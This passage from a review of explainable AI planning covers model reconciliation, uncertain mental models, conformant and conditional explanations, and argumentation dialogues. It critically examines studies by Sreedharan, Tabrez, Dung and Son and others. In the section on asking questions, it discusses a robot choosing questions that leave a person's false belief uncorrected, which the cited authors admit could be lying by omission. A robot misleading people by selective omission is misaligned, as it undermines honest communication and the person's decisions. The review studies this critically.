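The score of 0.935 is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps people found puzzling. If they had found 90 per cent of the steps understandable, a program that always predicted "understandable" would have scored 0.9. The study also made its participants more alike than real users, by giving them the same facts and removing the seven who weren't puzzled. Unless those seven weren't paying attention, the robot had nothing to explain to them.

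Similar participants suited the study, which tested whether even people with the same background would react too differently for the method to work. The study doesn't show how well the method would work with a mixed group. In AIhub's *Interview with Aaquib Tabrez* (2024), Tabrez said of his own studies that no one model or solution satisfies everyone. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups, learning a labelling function for each group, then identifying which group a new user belongs to.

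### Working back from a question

A question about the robot is more direct evidence of M_H than the way a person moves. A user who asks "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" presumably thinks that the robot recognises cups, can see this one and knows how to grasp it. The system for wheelchair-mounted arms that Besch and colleagues built uses a language model to find out which of these assumptions is wrong, so it doesn't need a full est(M_H). The language model picks out the action and the object in the question, then makes up to four checks:

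1. Is the object in the robot's database? If not, the robot replies that it doesn't know the object.
2. Does the robot's model list the action as available now? If so, the robot replies that it can do it after all.
3. Is the object in the robot's model of the current scene? If not, the robot replies that it hasn't detected it.
4. Is an unmet requirement blocking the action? If so, the robot names the requirement. If not, it replies that nobody has trained it to do this.

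The search stops at the first check that produces an explanation, so a user with two mistaken assumptions at first hears about only one.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 prepared exchanges, each with a photograph, the robot's model of the scene and a user's question, and ran each exchange three times. In the 13 exchanges about objects missing from the robot's model, its explanations were always right. In the 11 about unmet requirements, they were right in 26 of 33 runs (78.79 per cent). In the other 16, the robot advised where to move the wheelchair for a better view, and its advice was right 78.12 per cent of the time. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both judged them, and these figures average their verdicts, though the two rarely disagreed.

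Most of the errors about requirements seemed to come from unusual names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes interpreted it as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy from 78.79 to 92.42 per cent, but the dictionary was tested on the same exchanges whose errors had suggested it. Colours could also cause errors. In one preliminary trial, the language model inferred that a "greenish mug" was present because the scene contained a green apple.

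For comparison, Besch and colleagues gave a vision-language model the photographs and questions without the robot's models, and it did considerably worse on all three kinds of exchange. This is expected, because a photograph of a closed drawer can't show that the robot has it recorded as open.

The test measured whether the system could find the entry in the robot's models that conflicted with a question. No users took part, so it did not measure whether a person asking the question would hold the belief that the system attributed to her. For example, someone who asks why the robot can't open a drawer might have no view on whether the drawer is already open.

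### Following a whole conversation

A team's conversation contains more evidence than a single question, but it is harder to interpret. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how well language models could follow such conversations, using recordings of pairs of people carrying out a search. A searcher moved through a building while a director elsewhere, whose map was partly incorrect, gave guidance over an audio link. Six of the recordings, with 1,142 utterances in total, included video.

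After each utterance, three language models updated a record of what the searcher and the director each believed, wanted and had agreed to do, including what each thought the other believed. The models had only the transcripts. Two people made a similar record from the dialogue alone, and two people who could also watch the video produced a reference record. A language model acting as judge then compared each record with the reference and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

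- a *contradiction* says the opposite of the reference;
- a *false belief* is wrong without directly contradicting the reference, such as putting a green box where the reference has a pink one;
- an *unsupported belief* is an addition that the reference neither confirms nor rules out;
- an *omission* leaves out something that the reference contains.

The counts for the six dialogues add up as follows:

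| Record made by | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | Discrepancies per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 | 1.08 |
| Gemma | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Two people without video | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 | 2.97 |

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz converted the counts for each dialogue into scores from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.770 to 1.000 for o3-mini, from 0.807 to 0.939 for Gemma, from 0.585 to 0.978 for the two people and from 0 to 0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4. The scale is relative, so a score of 1 means the best record in the study, which still had 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances.

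On these figures, two of the models did better than the people, but the judging was unreliable. Each model judged its own records, and Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the first dialogue by hand and found that 87.6 per cent of the discrepancies reported for o3-mini were real, compared with 79.1 per cent for Gemma, 72.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.4 per cent for the people. That left 98 real discrepancies for the people, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude Sonnet 4. The people therefore did best in the one dialogue that was checked, unless the judge overlooked more of their errors than of the models'.

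The people also added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any of the models. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report that the models' errors clustered around references to places and hesitations in speech. When the director said "uh" while describing a cubicle and a door, o3-mini inferred that the director had a new goal of confirming features of the surroundings. Both o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had their highest rates of unsupported beliefs in one of the shorter dialogues, although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that such beliefs build up in longer ones.

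Stronger models now exist and may do better. But no model can learn from a transcript what nobody said, such as what the searcher noticed in passing. The people's many contradictions suggest that this missing information was a large part of the difficulty, even allowing for poor judging. A robot might therefore gain more from knowing what is on the commander's screen than from a better language model.

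### How accurate the estimate has to be

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz weight every discrepancy equally, though their formula allows other weights. When a robot explains a plan, the only errors that matter are those that affect how the plan compares with other plans.

Suppose the collapsed building has 20 passages, and the robot gives each route a score, where lower is better. It plans to go through the south passage, which scores 6. The north route would score 4 and the east route 5, but both passages are blocked. Any route through the other 17 passages scores at least 10. The robot thinks the commander knows that the east passage is blocked but not that the north one is, so it tells her only about the north passage.

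If the robot is right about what she believes of these three passages and wrong about the other 17, its estimate is 15 per cent accurate, but the explanation works because the southern route is the best one on her corrected map. If the robot is instead wrong only about the east passage, which she thinks is open, its estimate is 95 per cent accurate. The explanation then fails because she still sees a route that looks better than the southern one. An average accuracy, such as the 0.935 in the warehouse study, therefore can't show whether a robot's explanations will work unless we also know where the errors are.

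The robot can work out which beliefs matter before it knows anything about the commander. It looks for routes that would be better than its own if every passage were open, and finds the northern and eastern ones. It needs to know what she believes about the passages on those two routes and about the south passage, which its own plan uses. If it can't tell, it can ask her, or send a conformant explanation, which works whatever she believes about them.

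SPEAR applies the same principle to the wording of a message. In one example from Tabrez and colleagues, the system tells someone that the central hallway is on fire, although parts of it are not. She ends up with some false beliefs but takes the best route out. Tabrez and colleagues also point out that a visitor may do better with "the north half of the building is on fire" than with a more exact message that names a conference room she has never heard of. Model reconciliation would rule out such messages because it requires every change to agree with M_R. The inaccuracy is harmless to someone who only has to leave, but a firefighter given the same message might not search rooms that are safe to enter.

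The beliefs that matter also change with the plan. If the south passage collapses, the robot has to choose a route through the other 17. Until then it has had no reason to find out what the commander believes about those passages, and its estimates may be wrong for every one of them.

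## Explaining in one direction when the person's beliefs are uncertain

If a robot can't tell whether the commander thinks a passage is open, it can ask her or look for a message that explains its plan whichever she believes. Such a message may include more than she needs to hear, but it doesn't require a reply.

### Putting probabilities on what she believes

So far, est(M_H) has been a single model. In their 2021 paper on the foundations of model reconciliation, Sreedharan and colleagues replace it with an *annotated model*, which separates what the robot is sure the person believes from what she might believe. An uncertain item can be a fact about the starting situation, part of the goal, or a requirement or effect of an action. Each uncertain item f has a probability p(f), the robot's confidence that f belongs to the person's model. With k uncertain items, there are up to 2^k candidate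 models, and the robot assumes that one of them is the person's actual model.

The *likelihood* of a candidate is the product of p(f) for each uncertain item f it contains and 1 − p(f) for each one it leaves out. Suppose a route shorter than the robot's runs through two passages in a row, and both have collapsed. The robot is 80 per cent sure the commander knows about the first collapse and 60 per cent sure she knows about the second.

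| Collapses the commander knows about | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| only the first | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| only the second | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

An explanation that covers everything except the two collapses works if she already knows about at least one of them, because one blocked passage is enough to rule out the shorter route. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total likelihood of the candidates in which it makes the robot's plan optimal, in this case 0.48 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.92.

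Mentioning either collapse would raise the robustness to 1. The extra item removes an 8 per cent chance of failure, so it is worth including if a failed explanation is more than 12.5 times as bad as adding one more item.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two beliefs are independent, which is often doubtful. A commander who learned of the collapses from drone footage probably saw both or neither. With the same probabilities of 80 and 60 per cent, the chance that she knows about neither could range from 0 to 20 per cent, so the robustness could range from 0.8 to 1.

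A *conformant explanation* has a robustness of 1, meaning that a single message makes the plan optimal in every candidate model. To find one, the robot only needs to know which items are uncertain, not their accurate probabilities or whether they are independent. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) sets a lower standard, requiring only that a message make the conclusion more probable, given the robot's uncertainty about the person.

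Sreedharan and colleagues warn that if the shortest explanation is computed separately for each candidate, the explanations may not be consistent with one another. The Fetch robot's one-line explanation, that moving requires a tucked arm, fails for a user who has read in the manual about lowering the torso. She needs to hear instead that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but that doesn't help a user who hasn't read the manual. Sending both explanations works for either user.

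### Sixteen models of a collapsed building

In the paper's rescue example, the robot is at point P1 and has to collect data at P5. It knows that any disagreement with the commander must concern one of four questions: whether the path from P1 to P9 is open, whether the path from P4 to P5 is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. Four yes-or-no questions give 2^4 = 16 candidate models. The conformant explanation has three items:

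- the robot cannot use its hands;
- clearing rubble requires hands;
- the path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

The first two items together rule out any plan in which the robot digs through the rubble. The robot has to send both, because in some candidates it has working hands and in others it can clear rubble without them. The third item rules out setting off directly for P9. The message leaves out the path from P4 to P5, so the robot's plan must be the best one whatever she believes about that path.

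The commander already knew that clearing rubble requires hands. She also already thought that the path from P1 to P9 was unusable, so only the first item is news to her. (The paper describes her belief about that path as false, which doesn't fit with an explanation that agrees with it.)

### Two tests instead of sixteen

To check a message directly, the robot would have to solve a separate planning problem for each of the sixteen models. Sreedharan and colleagues show that testing two of them is enough.

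In the *most permissive* model, every uncertain item is settled in the way that makes planning easiest, so both paths are open, the robot's hands work, and it doesn't need them to clear rubble. In the *most restrictive* model, both paths are closed, its hands don't work, and it can't clear rubble without them. The robot applies the message's corrections to both models. It then checks that its plan is optimal in the permissive model and can be carried out in the restrictive one.

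Any alternative plan the commander might have in mind works in at least one of the sixteen models, so it also works in the permissive model, where nothing is harder than in the others. If no plan in the permissive model costs less than the robot's, then no plan in the other fifteen does either. Similarly, if the robot's plan works in the restrictive model, where nothing is easier than in the others, it works in all sixteen. Its cost is the same in each because the annotated model leaves no uncertainty about what actions cost. A plan that meets both conditions is therefore optimal in every candidate model.

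This argument assumes that an action in the models may require a fact to be true but never require one to be false. Otherwise, adding facts could make planning harder.

The test is also exact, because the two extreme models are among the sixteen, so a message that fails in either isn't conformant. However, an extreme model may be one that nobody could hold. In a block-stacking problem, for example, it might place a block both in the robot's grip and on the table. Part of the robot's message may then address a belief that no one has.

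Checking that a plan works is far quicker than proving that no better plan exists, so each possible message needs only one slow test. With two candidate models, the search took 11.1 seconds, about the same as the 11.0 seconds needed to compute a separate explanation for each model. With sixteen models, it took 292 seconds instead of 936.

### Hearing what she already knows

Sreedharan and colleagues measured the length of conformant explanations on thirty standard planning problems, ten each about stacking blocks, delivering goods and exploring with a rover. They made each simulated person's model by removing five items from the robot's, then marked three items as uncertain. The thirty explanations contained 112 items, of which 51 were superfluous by the paper's count. Only four explanations had no superfluous items. The search took from under 2 seconds to 29 minutes.

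Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that superfluous items can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot. They left conformant explanations out of their studies with people, reasoning that these have the same properties as minimally complete ones. The two do share logical properties, but a minimally complete explanation for a known model includes nothing the listener already knows, whereas she already knew nearly half the items in these conformant explanations. How much people mind the superfluous items is therefore an open question.

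The robot can reduce the repetition by giving a higher penalty to items about uncertain beliefs, so that the search selects corrections she is known to need where possible. If those corrections alone can't form an explanation, the robot can turn some items into questions, but the result is then a conditional explanation rather than a one-way explanation.

A robustness of 1 also covers only the candidates on the robot's list. If the robot is wrongly sure that the commander knows the east passage is blocked, all its candidates contain that mistake, and even a conformant explanation may fail. Marking more beliefs as uncertain protects better against this, but usually makes the message longer. A robot that was sure of none of the commander's beliefs would have to state everything that could affect how its plan compares with others.

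### Several listeners at once

The same method can produce a single message for several people whose beliefs the robot knows. The robot treats items in everyone's model as certain and items in only some people's models as uncertain.

In another rescue example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot at P1 has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building before going to P5. The commander wrongly thinks the path from P1 to P9 is clear and the path from P2 to P3 is closed. The teammate makes the same two mistakes and also thinks the robot can't get from P4 to P5. The commander therefore expects the robot to go to P10, where the teammate is waiting. The teammate expects to hand over the tools at P9 and the robot to take a longer route to P5. The robot plans to meet the teammate at P4.

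One message with three corrections explains this plan to both of them. The commander doesn't need the correction about the path from P4 to P5, and the robot knows this. It could send her a shorter message, but a shared message takes less time to compute and ensures that both people hear the same thing. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the choice depends on the task and the team.

### When the person only lacks details

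The robot can do better when it has more information about how the person's model differs from its own. In the simplest case, she believes nothing false, but her model leaves out details that the robot's includes. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati introduced a method for this case in *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* and developed it further in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021).

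Such a model is called an *abstraction* of the robot's model, M_R. It is made by deleting a set of facts Λ everywhere they appear in M_R: in the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements and effects of actions. A state s then becomes s \ Λ, the same state without those facts. Deleting a fact can remove a requirement but never add one, so every plan that works in M_R also works in the abstraction. The person may therefore mistake an impossible plan for a workable one, but not the reverse.

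The main example is a Mars rover that has to sample a rock. It plans to return to its lander, recharge, then drive to the rock and sample it. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent, but her model doesn't include this. The rover tells her that its battery is now below that level, that sampling requires it to be above, and that recharging at the lander will raise it. Once these three facts are added to her model, the plan she suggested no longer works in it.

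An engineer who already knew about the battery would ask a different question, such as why the rover doesn't charge itself from its solar panels on the way. The robot would answer that the panels aren't active. In general, the robot answers "Why not plan Q?" by finding the least costly set of details that makes Q fail when added to the person's model.

The person's question makes the exchange two-way, but the robot needs no other input from her. If the robot could predict the question, it could answer it in advance.

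### Why it is safe to assume too much ignorance

The robot doesn't know exactly which details the operator lacks. It considers all the abstractions she might have and drops those in which her plan fails, since she wouldn't have suggested a plan she could see was impossible. It then looks for an explanation that works for the remaining abstraction that leaves out the most detail. If no single abstraction leaves out everything the others do, the explanation has to work for each of the most abstract ones.

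This explanation also works if she knows more than the robot assumed. Once she has heard about the battery, she can see that her plan fails because sampling requires a charge that nothing in the plan provides. If she also knows how much storage the rover has, she may have another reason to reject the plan, but the battery would still lack the charge for sampling.

The Fetch robot's one-line explanation, by contrast, could fail when the user learned only half of what she was missing. With an abstraction, she can't learn only half, because the robot adds each detail together with every action that requires or affects it. The resulting explanation is monotonic, so nothing true that she learns later will make plan Q look workable again.

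Assuming the operator knows less than she does doesn't make the explanation longer either. She thinks her plan would work, so she can't already know any detail that rules it out. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the best explanation for the most ignorant candidates is also the best one for her, as long as the robot explains only by adding whole details.

However, all this applies only to the plans she names. Once the robot has ruled out plan Q, she may think of another plan she prefers to the robot's, and the robot will have to address that one too.

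Sometimes the person suggests a plan that works but costs more than she thinks, perhaps because she doesn't know that some of the boxes are heavy. The method assigns each action the lowest cost consistent with what she knows, so adding details to her model can raise a plan's cost but never lower it. If her plan costs more than the robot's in one version of her model, it also costs more in every more detailed version.

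Designers can also influence which details the robot chooses. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), an earlier account of the same method, describes a robot that puts away groceries. It can't place a jar of sugar on a high shelf, so it plans to ask for help. If a novice asks why it doesn't do the job alone, its answer is about what it can reach. If an expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, it explains that this grip would make it hit the table. The 2021 paper gives a way to rank the details so that the robot mentions geometry only when a simpler reason isn't enough.

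### How large the explanations are

Finding the least costly explanation becomes hard when the person asks about many plans at once. Each detail rules out some of the plans, and the robot needs the cheapest set of details that rules out all of them. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. A quicker method repeatedly chooses the detail with the lowest cost for each additional plan it rules out. If one detail can rule out at most k plans, the result costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum. (The papers give the factor as ln k, which can't be right when k is 1, because it would then be zero.)

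Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on thirty problems in each of five standard planning domains. The table gives the average number of changes to the person's model in the least costly explanation.

| Domain | To rule out one plan | To rule out four plans | To add every missing detail (four-plan problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 3.6 | 10.9 | 192.8 |
| Mixing drinks | 6.9 | 17.2 | 90.7 |
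| Woodworking | 14.5 | 28.6 | 154.0 |
| Satellites | 18.7 | 43.3 | 62.7 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 51.2 | 136.4 | 220.7 |

One detail was always enough to rule out one plan, as the theory implies, because a plan fails if a single requirement is unmet. But one detail can affect many parts of a model. In Sokoban, a detail changed the model in 51 places on average. That is far too many to list for a person, so a designer would have to find a shorter way to describe the change.

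Finding the explanation with the fewest changes for one plan took under 8 seconds on average in every domain. For four plans, it took up to 204 seconds, in the rover domain. The quicker method reduced this to 49 seconds, and its explanations contained only 5 per cent more changes.

The 2021 paper also tested whether people find abstract explanations easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. They knew which actions were available but not what each one required or did. Whenever a player tried something impossible, the game displayed the reason. Half the players saw the complete model of the game each time, and the other half saw a version reduced to the facts involved in their mistakes.

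The players who saw less detail finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others. They rated their workload at 8.4 on a 20-point scale, compared with 10.1, and most of that difference came from mental demand. The paper reports only averages for these two small groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the differences was due to chance. The result supports leaving out irrelevant details, but the players started with almost no beliefs about the rules, so they had few false beliefs to correct.

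Fewer details also give the person less to work out. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, the same researchers later used model simplification specifically for people who reason less well than the system does.

### When she believes something false

This account doesn't cover a person with a false belief. Suppose the operator knows that sampling requires a charged battery and that the lander can charge it, but she thinks driving recharges it too. She asks the same question as before, and the robot concludes that she doesn't know about the battery requirement. It tells her that sampling needs a charge and that the lander provides one. She already knew both facts, so her own plan still seems to work. The robot has only added facts, when she needs to give up the belief that driving recharges the battery.

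The original conference paper excluded such people. The 2021 paper includes them by having the robot assume that the person could be wrong about any fact in its model. When the robot chooses a fact to explain, it has to make sure she correctly understands everything that requires or affects that fact. In this case, she has to learn that driving doesn't recharge the battery. Her plan then fails whatever else she believes, provided her model contains no facts that the robot's lacks. But the message can be much longer, because it covers every use of the fact, including many she may already know.

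Even this guarantee covers only the operator's plan. Suppose she wrongly thinks rocks block the way to the lander. The robot can convince her that driving straight to the sample won't work, but she will then think neither plan can succeed. If the robot suspects she may be wrong about the rocks, it can add that belief to its list of uncertain items and send a conformant explanation. Otherwise it has no reason to mention the rocks, and it will learn of her mistake only if she objects.

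## What questions and dialogue add, and what they cost

A robot that is unsure what the commander believes can ask her a question before explaining. Her answer may let it say much less. But a question takes up her time, and it helps only if the robot can rely on her answer.

### One question before explaining

Sreedharan and colleagues define a *conditional explanation* as a policy for choosing the robot's next move based on what the robot still doesn't know about the person's model. Each move is either a correction to that model or a question about one uncertain item. The robot tracks its uncertainty with the same two extreme models, the most permissive and the most restrictive, that it uses to test a conformant explanation. It updates both after each correction or answer.

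In the collapsed-building example, the robot asks, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" The commander says yes. The robot then works out that its plan is optimal in every model she could still have, so it has nothing left to explain. If she had said the path was free, the robot would have gone back to its full conformant explanation.

The simplest way to build a conditional explanation is to turn each uncertain item of a conformant explanation into a question. For example, the robot asks the commander whether clearing rubble requires hands, and tells her only if she doesn't know. This spares her from hearing what she already knows, but it doesn't reduce the number of messages, because each question replaces one statement and the robot may still have to make that statement. Asking is worthwhile only if people mind redundant statements more than they mind answering questions.

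To find shorter exchanges, Sreedharan and colleagues use AO*, a standard search algorithm for problems in which the solver controls some steps but not others. The robot chooses its own messages, so it needs only one good option at each point. But each question has two possible answers, which the robot doesn't control, so the search must find a way to complete the explanation after either one.

Standard AO* would reject the one-question exchange because it adds up the costs of both branches. Suppose the full explanation has three items, each item costs 1, and so does a question. The "yes" branch costs nothing more and the "no" branch costs 3. With the question, the total is 4, so the search would choose to send the three items straight away. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the longer branch. If the branches cost h_1 and h_2, together they count as

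min(h_1, h_2) + γ max(h_1, h_2),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. In the example, asking first now costs 1 + 3γ, which is less than 3 if γ is below two thirds. At γ = 1 the search is standard AO*. At γ = 0 it ignores the longer branch completely, so it would choose a question that had almost no chance of a helpful answer.

### When asking pays

The discount is the same for every question, however likely each answer may be. A robot that has reasonable probabilities for the commander's beliefs can work out the expected cost instead. Suppose again that the full message costs 3 and a question costs 1. With probability p she says yes, which ends the matter. Otherwise the robot sends the full message. On average, asking first costs

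1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p,

which is less than 3 when p is greater than one third. If p is 0.9, asking reduces the expected cost from 3 to 1.3. If p is 0.2, it raises the cost to 3.4, although a search with γ = 0.5 would choose to ask in both cases. In general, a question that costs q is worth asking before a message that costs L if p is greater than q/L, so questions are most useful before long explanations. A "no" can be useful too. If it lets the robot cut the message to two items, asking is cheaper on average whenever there is any chance of a "yes".

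This calculation leaves out the option of telling the commander the fact instead of asking about it. If the path has collapsed, the robot can say so. She will then believe the same thing as if she had answered yes, so a single statement explains the plan without requiring a reply. Even the question "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" tells her about the collapse.

So the robot would need the full message after a "no" only if the path is open in M_R. The robot then can't say that the path has collapsed, and should ask a neutral question about what she believes. If she wrongly thinks the path has collapsed, the plan already looks optimal to her, and the robot doesn't correct her. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such questions exploit a person's lack of knowledge and could count as lying by omission, though they add that people also select which reasons to mention. The omission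 may matter later, for instance if she sends a second team the long way round to avoid a path that is open.

Asking has a clearer advantage when one answer reveals several beliefs. Suppose the three items the robot wants to explain are all visible in some drone footage. The robot can ask, "Have you seen the footage?" If she says yes, it doesn't need to explain any of them. No single statement could do the same, because telling her that the footage exists wouldn't tell her what is in it. However, the robot needs to know which beliefs go together, and the annotated model doesn't record that.

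### Questions from the person

The person can also ask first. In a *contrastive question*, she asks why the robot chose one thing and not another, and the alternative she names shows what she expected. For example, the robot has narrowed the commander's beliefs down to sixteen possible models, which differ on whether two paths are open, whether the robot's hands work and whether it needs them to clear rubble. The commander asks why it doesn't go from P1 to P9 and clear the rubble on the way.

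If she asks only about plans she thinks would work, she must believe that the path from P1 to P9 is open, which leaves eight models. She must also believe that the robot can clear rubble, either because its hands work or because it doesn't need them. That leaves six, so the robot has ruled out ten models without asking her anything.

Her question also shows which part of the explanation she needs. The robot can answer by telling her that the path from P1 to P9 is blocked, and leave out the two items about hands and rubble. But if she then asks why it doesn't dig through somewhere else, it will have to send those too, and she will have asked two questions to get the three items that a single message would have given her. Answering questions as they arise therefore saves effort if she has one alternative in mind, but not if she has several.

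A contrastive question is not conclusive evidence of what the person asking it believes. She may suspect that the path is blocked and want to know whether the robot has checked. The robot also can't tell from the question alone which belief makes the alternative look better to her. A route can look shorter because she doesn't know about a wall, because she overestimates what the robot can do, or both.

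### Proposals and responses

*On Model Reconciliation*, by Ho Tuan Dung and Tran Cao Son, turns such alternatives into a complete method for a robot that starts without knowing M_H. Each party's model is a logic program, a set of rules that a solver can use to find plans, and the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. Dung and Son assume that the two parties communicate perfectly, are honest, and share a vocabulary.

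In each round, the robot sends a *proposal*, which consists of its plan and a set of corrections. The first proposal contains no corrections. The person can respond in four ways:

- She accepts the plan, because it is optimal in her corrected model.
- She says that some of the corrections are redundant, because her model already agrees with them.
- She says that the plan can't work, and names the action that fails and the fact responsible.
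- She offers a shorter plan that works in her corrected model.

The robot keeps a queue of possible proposals and tries those with the fewest corrections first. If the person says that an action fails, the robot looks for something that would make the action work in her model, such as an effect of an earlier action that she doesn't know about. If she offers a shorter plan, the robot finds out why that plan fails in M_R and suggests corrections that would make it fail in her model too.

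In the main example, block *a* is on top of block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on top of *a*. The robot plans to lift *a* off *b*, put it on the table, pick up *b* and place it on *a*. The person replies that it could just place *b* on *a*. The robot tells her it must be holding a block before it can place it. She then suggests picking up *b* and placing it on *a*. The robot tells her it can't pick up a block that has another on top, and she accepts the four-step plan. Each of her suggestions works as a contrastive question and helps the robot find something missing from her model.

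Her one remaining error is that she doesn't know the robot can lift one block off another only if the first is resting on the second. The error makes no difference to this plan, so the robot can't detect it. It shows up in a later problem, when she suggests lifting a block off one that it isn't on.

Dung and Son tested the method on twelve standard planning problems, each with six kinds of change to the person's model. A program played the person. The exchanges took from one to seven rounds, and the number depended little on how much there was to explain. One exchange delivered 41 corrections in three rounds, while another took seven rounds to deliver 11. A single response can list every action missing from the person's model, so the robot can supply them all at once.

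The slowest exchange took 69 minutes, nearly all of it spent planning. Two earlier methods that were given M_H solved the same problem in 23 seconds and just over 5 minutes. Dung and Son consider this comparison unfair because their robot had to find out what the other methods were given.

The time a real person would need is a more serious concern. In each round, the program playing the person first checked the corrections against its model. If none was redundant, it tested the robot's plan, and if the plan worked, it searched for a shorter one. A commander would have to do this in her head while running the rest of the operation. If she couldn't think of a shorter plan, she would accept the robot's, even if her own model allowed one.

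The method also doesn't protect against mistaken replies. When the person says that a correction is redundant, the robot adds it to a list of items to leave out of later proposals and never removes it. If she thinks she already knew about a blocked path but has confused it with another, the robot may never send her the correction she needs.

### Arguing until she has nothing left to ask

Dung and Son's exchange ends when the person accepts that the plan is optimal. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead want the person to understand the robot's decision from the robot's point of view, even if she disagrees with it. Their method, *dialectical reconciliation*, also starts without M_H. The person's knowledge base contains what she thinks the robot knows, and it can be empty.

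An *argument* for a claim is a consistent set of statements that proves it, with nothing superfluous. A *counterargument* is an argument whose premises can't all be true together with the premises of the argument it opposes. The two parties take turns and have four moves:

- *Query*: the person asks for an argument.
- *Support*: the robot gives one.
- *Refute*: either party gives a counterargument.
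- *Understand*: a party has nothing further to add.

The person starts by asking about the decision. After that, she refutes something the robot has said if she can. If she can't, she asks about one of its premises, and if she can do neither, she says "understand," which ends the dialogue. Neither party may repeat an argument, but each may use the other's statements in a counterargument.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends, because each party has a finite number of statements and always has a legal move. They also prove that every completed dialogue succeeds, meaning that the decision follows from the person's knowledge base once she has added the robot's arguments and dropped whatever conflicts with them. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the robot's first argument already proves the decision, so a person who updated her beliefs in this way would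 reach the same conclusion after one message. The rest of the dialogue adds support for the premises she asks about.

In the worked example, the person's last move before the dialogue closes is an objection the robot can't answer. The robot says "understand", and then she does too. When she updates her knowledge base, she drops the rule her objection depended on. This makes sense if the aim is only to represent what the robot believes. But an objection the robot can't answer may mean the robot is wrong, and in this method the objection has no effect on the robot's knowledge.

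Vasileiou and colleagues measure understanding by calculating how similar the two knowledge bases are. In the worked example, the similarity reaches 0.90 after the dialogue and 0.50 after a single message. But the dialogue adds seven statements to the person's knowledge base and the single message adds three, and this kind of measure gives a higher score to whichever method adds more statements. In tests on randomly generated knowledge bases, dialogue usually increased the similarity more, but some dialogues took over 100 moves, too many for a commander to have time for.

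### How people explain things to each other

Both methods impose rules that researchers devised. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) instead derived rules from 398 recorded explanations. These came from journalists' interviews, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, supreme court transcripts and conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers labelled each part of a conversation, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument, then grouped the labels and studied their order.

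In the resulting protocol, a conversation can open with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer can answer a question immediately or ask for clarification first. After an explanation, the listener can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts a smaller conversation inside the explanation, where the explainer can concede, argue back or explain further.

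Argument was common between people, except on Reddit, but rare when one party was a chatbot. If people seldom argue with machines, a robot that relies on objections to find its mistakes or learn what someone believes may hear very few. The recordings predate 2019, though, and people may argue more readily with current systems.

In every group except the Reddit sessions, conversations most often ended with an explanation rather than the listener's acknowledgement. Vasileiou and colleagues require the person to say that she understands before the dialogue can stop. A robot that followed this rule might spend a lot of time waiting for an acknowledgement that people often don't give.

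Madumal and colleagues then tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's moves from his eye movements and earlier play, and a hidden researcher put its predictions into words. One player disputed a prediction, saying the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed, since the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and gave a new prediction. The player's objection led the agent to change what it said about the game, which can't happen in either of the formal methods.

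Of 101 conversations, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players started something new before finishing the previous exchange, such as beginning an argument straight after a follow-up question. The hidden researcher had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players could break it. The test shows that people can comfortably talk to a machine in this way, but it didn't measure whether the dialogue helped them understand the explanations better or play better.

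### One message compared with a dialogue

Vasileiou and colleagues did test understanding, in a study with 97 participants. Each read about a new home robot called Roomie that showed a red "disconnected" icon, although its app showed it as connected, the cable was secure and a light by the internet port was flashing. Forty-nine participants received a single explanation, which the researchers computed assuming that participants knew only what they had read in the introduction. The other 48 had a dialogue with Roomie, choosing from prepared questions and objections, and could stop at any point.

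Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were that Roomie had a hardware lock, its licence had expired, its battery was low and its app was out of date. The dialogue group got 2.60 right on average, and the group given the single explanation got 0.30.

The difference is very large, but the single-explanation group did much worse than random guessing, which would average 1 out of 4 because each question had four options. This suggests that something was leading them to wrong answers. The introduction is a likely cause. It said, for example, that the flashing light suggested the port was in use, and "Internet port was in use" was one of the wrong answers.

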